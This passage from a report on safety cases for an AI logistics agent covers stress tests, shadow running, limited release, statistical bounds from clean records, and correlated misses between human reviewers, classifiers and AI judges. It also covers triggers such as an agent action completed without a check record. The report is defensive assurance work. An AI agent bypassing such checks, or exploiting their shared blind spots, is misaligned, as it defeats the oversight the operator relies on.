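The [fallback rule](#falling-back-stopping-and-undoing-actions) for Hub B takes over once more than 30 trucks are parked there or on their way. On a typical afternoon, the agent might add five before the next check and one might arrive unbooked, for a total of 36. In the worst case within the range, the total is:

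$$30 + 10 + 6 = 46$$

The yard overflows, so the rule has to take over at 24. The drawback is that the agent loses control earlier on afternoons when the yard would not have overflowed. If a seventh unbooked truck arrives, an alarm should sound, because the stress test does not cover those conditions.

The method finds only the worst case in the chosen range, so it will never produce the closure of two hubs on one day if nobody includes it. *Assured Autonomy* is a conceptual paper and reports no trial of the protocol. Dai and colleagues favour a particular type of generative model for producing extreme scenarios, but the yard example needs only three numbers. They would treat simulations with language-model agents as evidence about a policy, but wouldn't let the output drive real decisions without further checks, partly because people and language models can behave differently in unfamiliar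 conditions.

#### Shadow running

Shadow running exposes the agent to live data before its decisions can do harm. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports that, in experiments with updates to robot software, isolated tests caught 60% of the detected faults and shadow running caught the other 40%. The isolated tests never caught unstable retries, which depended on live timing.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a check on an AI agent's output that raised a false alarm on its first day in shadow mode. About ten sources used the same star-rating field, and the check flagged the repetition as a sign of fabricated content. The developers fixed the check that day, and it raised no alarms in the next 26 days. This suggests that false alarms had become rarer, but it can't show that the check would catch a real fault.

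A shadow run cannot show how people would react to the agent's commands, because no one receives them. In live operation, a driver might phone to say that the road to Hub B is closed to heavy trucks. A supplier that receives two large orders in a week might ration its stock or raise its price.

Shadow running also hides unstable ordering. The agent sees the stock that results from the human buyer's orders, so it starts from a sensible position every morning. Swings that would grow if the agent's own orders went out never build up.

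#### Limited release

A limited release carries out real actions within narrow bounds. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists several possible bounds, including limits on which users and tools are involved, how many calls the agent may make and how much it may spend. It also requires a stop condition and a person with the authority to stop the release. For an agent that changes records or triggers outside processes, it suggests that shadow running or approval of each action may be more suitable than live execution.

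The distributor could combine these ideas in a thirty-day limited release. The agent might make up to ten reroutes a day from Hub A and place orders of up to $2,000 with two suppliers that have agreed to take part. The release would stop if a reroute put any driver over the legal hours limit or if a supplier received a duplicate order, and the night dispatcher could stop it at any time. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) also calls for setting the stopping criteria in advance. A manager who sets them after the first bad order may be tempted to excuse that order.

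Two willing suppliers and ten trucks a day are still an easy test. The distributor also can't use its other five hubs as an independent comparison, because all six share trucks and suppliers. If the agent takes the last free truck for Hub A, the delay may occur at Hub D.

### How much a clean record proves

For *n* independent actions without a failure, the 3/*n* rule of thumb approximates the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

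$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If the agent completes 300,000 actions without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 100,000. At that failure rate, a run of this length would have no failures 5% of the time. At 20,000 actions a day, the run takes 15 days.

Even at this figure, the agent could fail once every five days. The figure also combines all kinds of action. If the agent moves chlorine once a week, it makes about two such moves in the 15 days, and two moves without a failure give an upper bound of 78% on the failure rate per move.

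#### When failures come as bad days

The actions aren't independent either. A failed yard feed can spoil every reroute for an afternoon, while the next day is fine. If failures come as bad days, the evidence consists of 15 clean days, not 300,000 clean actions:

$$1 - 0.05^{1/15} \approx 0.18$$

Up to 18% of days could be bad, or about 66 a year. To get the bound down to 1%, the distributor would need 299 clean days in a row, nearly ten months. Those days would also have to resemble future days, so clean days in a quiet spring would be weak evidence about December.

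Huang's data have the same problem on a smaller scale. The agent obeyed one rule in all 456 runs, but the runs were four attempts at each of 114 tasks. Treating every run as independent gives an upper bound of 0.66% on the violation rate. Counting each task once gives 2.6%, which Huang considers the right figure.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model that covers the cases between full independence and complete clustering. Let *x* be the overall failure rate and *λ* the chance that one failure follows another. The probability of *n* successes in a row is:

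$$(1-x)\left(1 - \frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}$$

If *λ* equals *x*, the tests are independent. If *λ* is 1, the formula reduces to 1 − *x*, so any number of clean tests counts as a single clean test.

Suppose the agent gets one dock swap in 1,000 wrong. If the errors are independent, it has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 swaps without a mistake. If each error has a 99% chance of being followed by another, errors come in runs that average 100, and the chance of 3,000 clean swaps rises to 97%. The overall error rate is the same in both cases, but in the second, a clean record is almost no evidence that the rate is below one in 1,000.

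*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a companion paper by the same researchers, lists reasons for such clusters. Software can corrupt its internal state after one failure, or its surroundings can become steadily harder to handle. Both could happen at the distributor. An agent that has recorded a false dock change will plan from it for hours, and a hub closure strains every part of the network at once.

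#### Better evidence than waiting

The distributor can simulate bad days instead of waiting for enough real ones. If it runs 300 separately generated disruptions and none leads to a hazard, the upper bound on the chance of a hazard per simulated disruption is about 1%. How well that bound applies to real disruptions depends on how closely the simulation matches them. For bans such as the one on unlisted chlorine bays, a gate gives stronger evidence than any number of hazard-free runs, because a working gate refuses the banned command every time.

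Clean days also can't be pooled across branches to give a single low bound for the whole case. Huang shows that the upper bounds for separate hazards add up, even if the failures are related. If each of the six hazards has a bound of 1% of days at 95% confidence, the bound for days with at least one of them is 6%, and the confidence drops to 70%.

### Whether the layers fail together

Several branches rely on more than one check. Multiplying the checks' miss rates to get a combined risk is valid only if their failures are independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which, under that assumption, several protections that each fail 1% of the time reduce the combined risk to one in ten billion.

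The counts from Anthropic's [study of 1,053 testers](#human-approval-and-supervision) allow a test of that assumption. The testers approved 910 of the dangerous commands and the classifier allowed 116. If their misses were independent, the number that both missed should be about:

$$\frac{910 \times 116}{1{,}053} \approx 100$$

The actual number was 110. This comparison is arithmetic on the published counts, not a result that Anthropic reports. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

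There was little room for more than ten extra misses, because the classifier missed only 116 commands and both could not have missed more than that. The result is therefore about 60% of the way from independence to complete overlap. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, which were the ones the company most needed them to refuse.

Yang tested AI judges on 560 actions that the checks should have blocked, and found a much larger overlap in what the judges missed. If their errors were independent, two judges that each missed 10.5% of the actions would both have missed 1.1%, but they both missed 5.2%. Fixed rules combined with one judge missed 7 of the 560, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

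To compare such pairs, Yang calculates how many independent layers a stack is worth:

$$n = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}$$

*P*<sub>joint</sub> is the share that every layer misses, and *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. The two judges count as about 1.3 layers and the mixed pair as about 2, so adding a second AI judge helped much less than its own accuracy suggested. Dai and colleagues also argue from theory that "AI checks AI" is a weak safeguard, because the second model often shares the first one's data and blind spots.

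Shared blind spots explain only part of the overlap, since some bad actions are hard for anyone to recognise. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the overlap to difficulty, depending on the method. The cause matters little for the size of the risk. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of bad orders. If their misses were independent, one bad order in 1,000 would get past all three. But if 5% of bad orders are so well disguised that every check misses them, about 50 in 1,000 get through.

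Yang didn't test the checks against an attacker who adapts to them, so the mixed pair's good result doesn't show that the pair would withstand one. The result also depends on how Yang counts actions that a check refers to a person. Counting those as missed instead of caught reversed five conclusions. Because the testers approved so many dangerous commands, the distributor should count a referral as a catch only if the reviewer then refuses the action.

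For its safety case, the distributor would have to send the same bad actions through all its checks and count those that none of them stops. If it tested 300 realistic bad actions and at least one check stopped each of them, it could claim that the checks together miss fewer than about 1% of such actions. Separate accuracy figures for each check can't support that claim.

### Changes that reopen a claim

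A safety case can become false while people still rely on it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) therefore calls for one list of the conditions that invalidate a case and another of the events that require a new assessment. In the review of 112 studies, at most 10% linked their claims to monitoring and decisions after launch.

The distributor doesn't have to redo everything after each change. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends tracing a change to the specific claims, assumptions and tests that it affects:

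| Change | Claims to reopen | Claims that can usually stand |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Ordering, behaviour after a refusal, joint miss rates | The hours calculation, the robot's sensor |
| New supplier | Ordering, duplicate protection, cancellation deadlines | Drivers' hours, chlorine, robots |
| New hub | Yard space, chlorine bays, robots, travel times, fallback routes | The cap on each order |
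| New source of travel times | Drivers' hours, arrival times at the yards | Chlorine, robots |
| Change in driving law | The rule table and all tests based on it | Ordering, chlorine |
| More authority for the agent | Every claim about the actions it may now take | Claims about unrelated actions |

A model update is the most disruptive change, because the agent's record comes from the old version. Test results for a check that doesn't use the model still apply, but the distributor has to confirm that the new version can't bypass the check.

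The distributor may not know that the model has changed. In 50 of the 112 batches in Yang's study, the vendor supplied a version of one model other than the one intended. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the change was a field that recorded which model had answered each call. The distributor should log that field for every action and compare it with the version named in the safety case.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes marking uncertain claims in advance, so that people can quickly find the parts that need new evidence after a software change or a persistent alert. The mark can include an estimate of the work involved. In the traffic jam example, the work for a new source of travel times might be another comparison with 2,000 past trips.

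#### Observations that suspend the case

Some observations can't wait for a review. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that assurance lapse automatically when an important condition changes. For the distributor, suspending a claim should also suspend the authority that rests on it and bring in the fallback:

| Observation | What the distributor suspends |
|---|---|
| A completed action has no matching record of a check | Everything, because every branch assumes that the checks can't be avoided |
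| The model version differs from the one in the case | All actions that depend on the model's judgement |
| The check allowed a trip that broke the legal hours on the data it had | All reroutes |
| A person was in a robot's path and the robot didn't stop | Robots of that type at every hub |
| A hub had more trucks than places | Diversions to every hub that uses the same rule |
| Order variance stayed above its limit for two weeks | Free choice of order quantities, with a fixed formula in its place |
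| A stop drill took longer than the harm it was meant to prevent | The actions that the drill covered |

For supply chains, Dai and colleagues suggest responding in two stages. Repeated capacity limits, longer delivery times or growing order variance first trigger a conservative ordering rule. If the problem persists, a person has to authorise the orders.

Smaller warning signs should prompt a review of a claim before it has to be suspended. For drivers' hours, a useful safety performance indicator could be the share of rerouted drivers who arrive with less than fifteen minutes of legal driving time left. If that share doubles in a month, the half-hour margin is probably too small, even if no driver has yet exceeded the legal limit.
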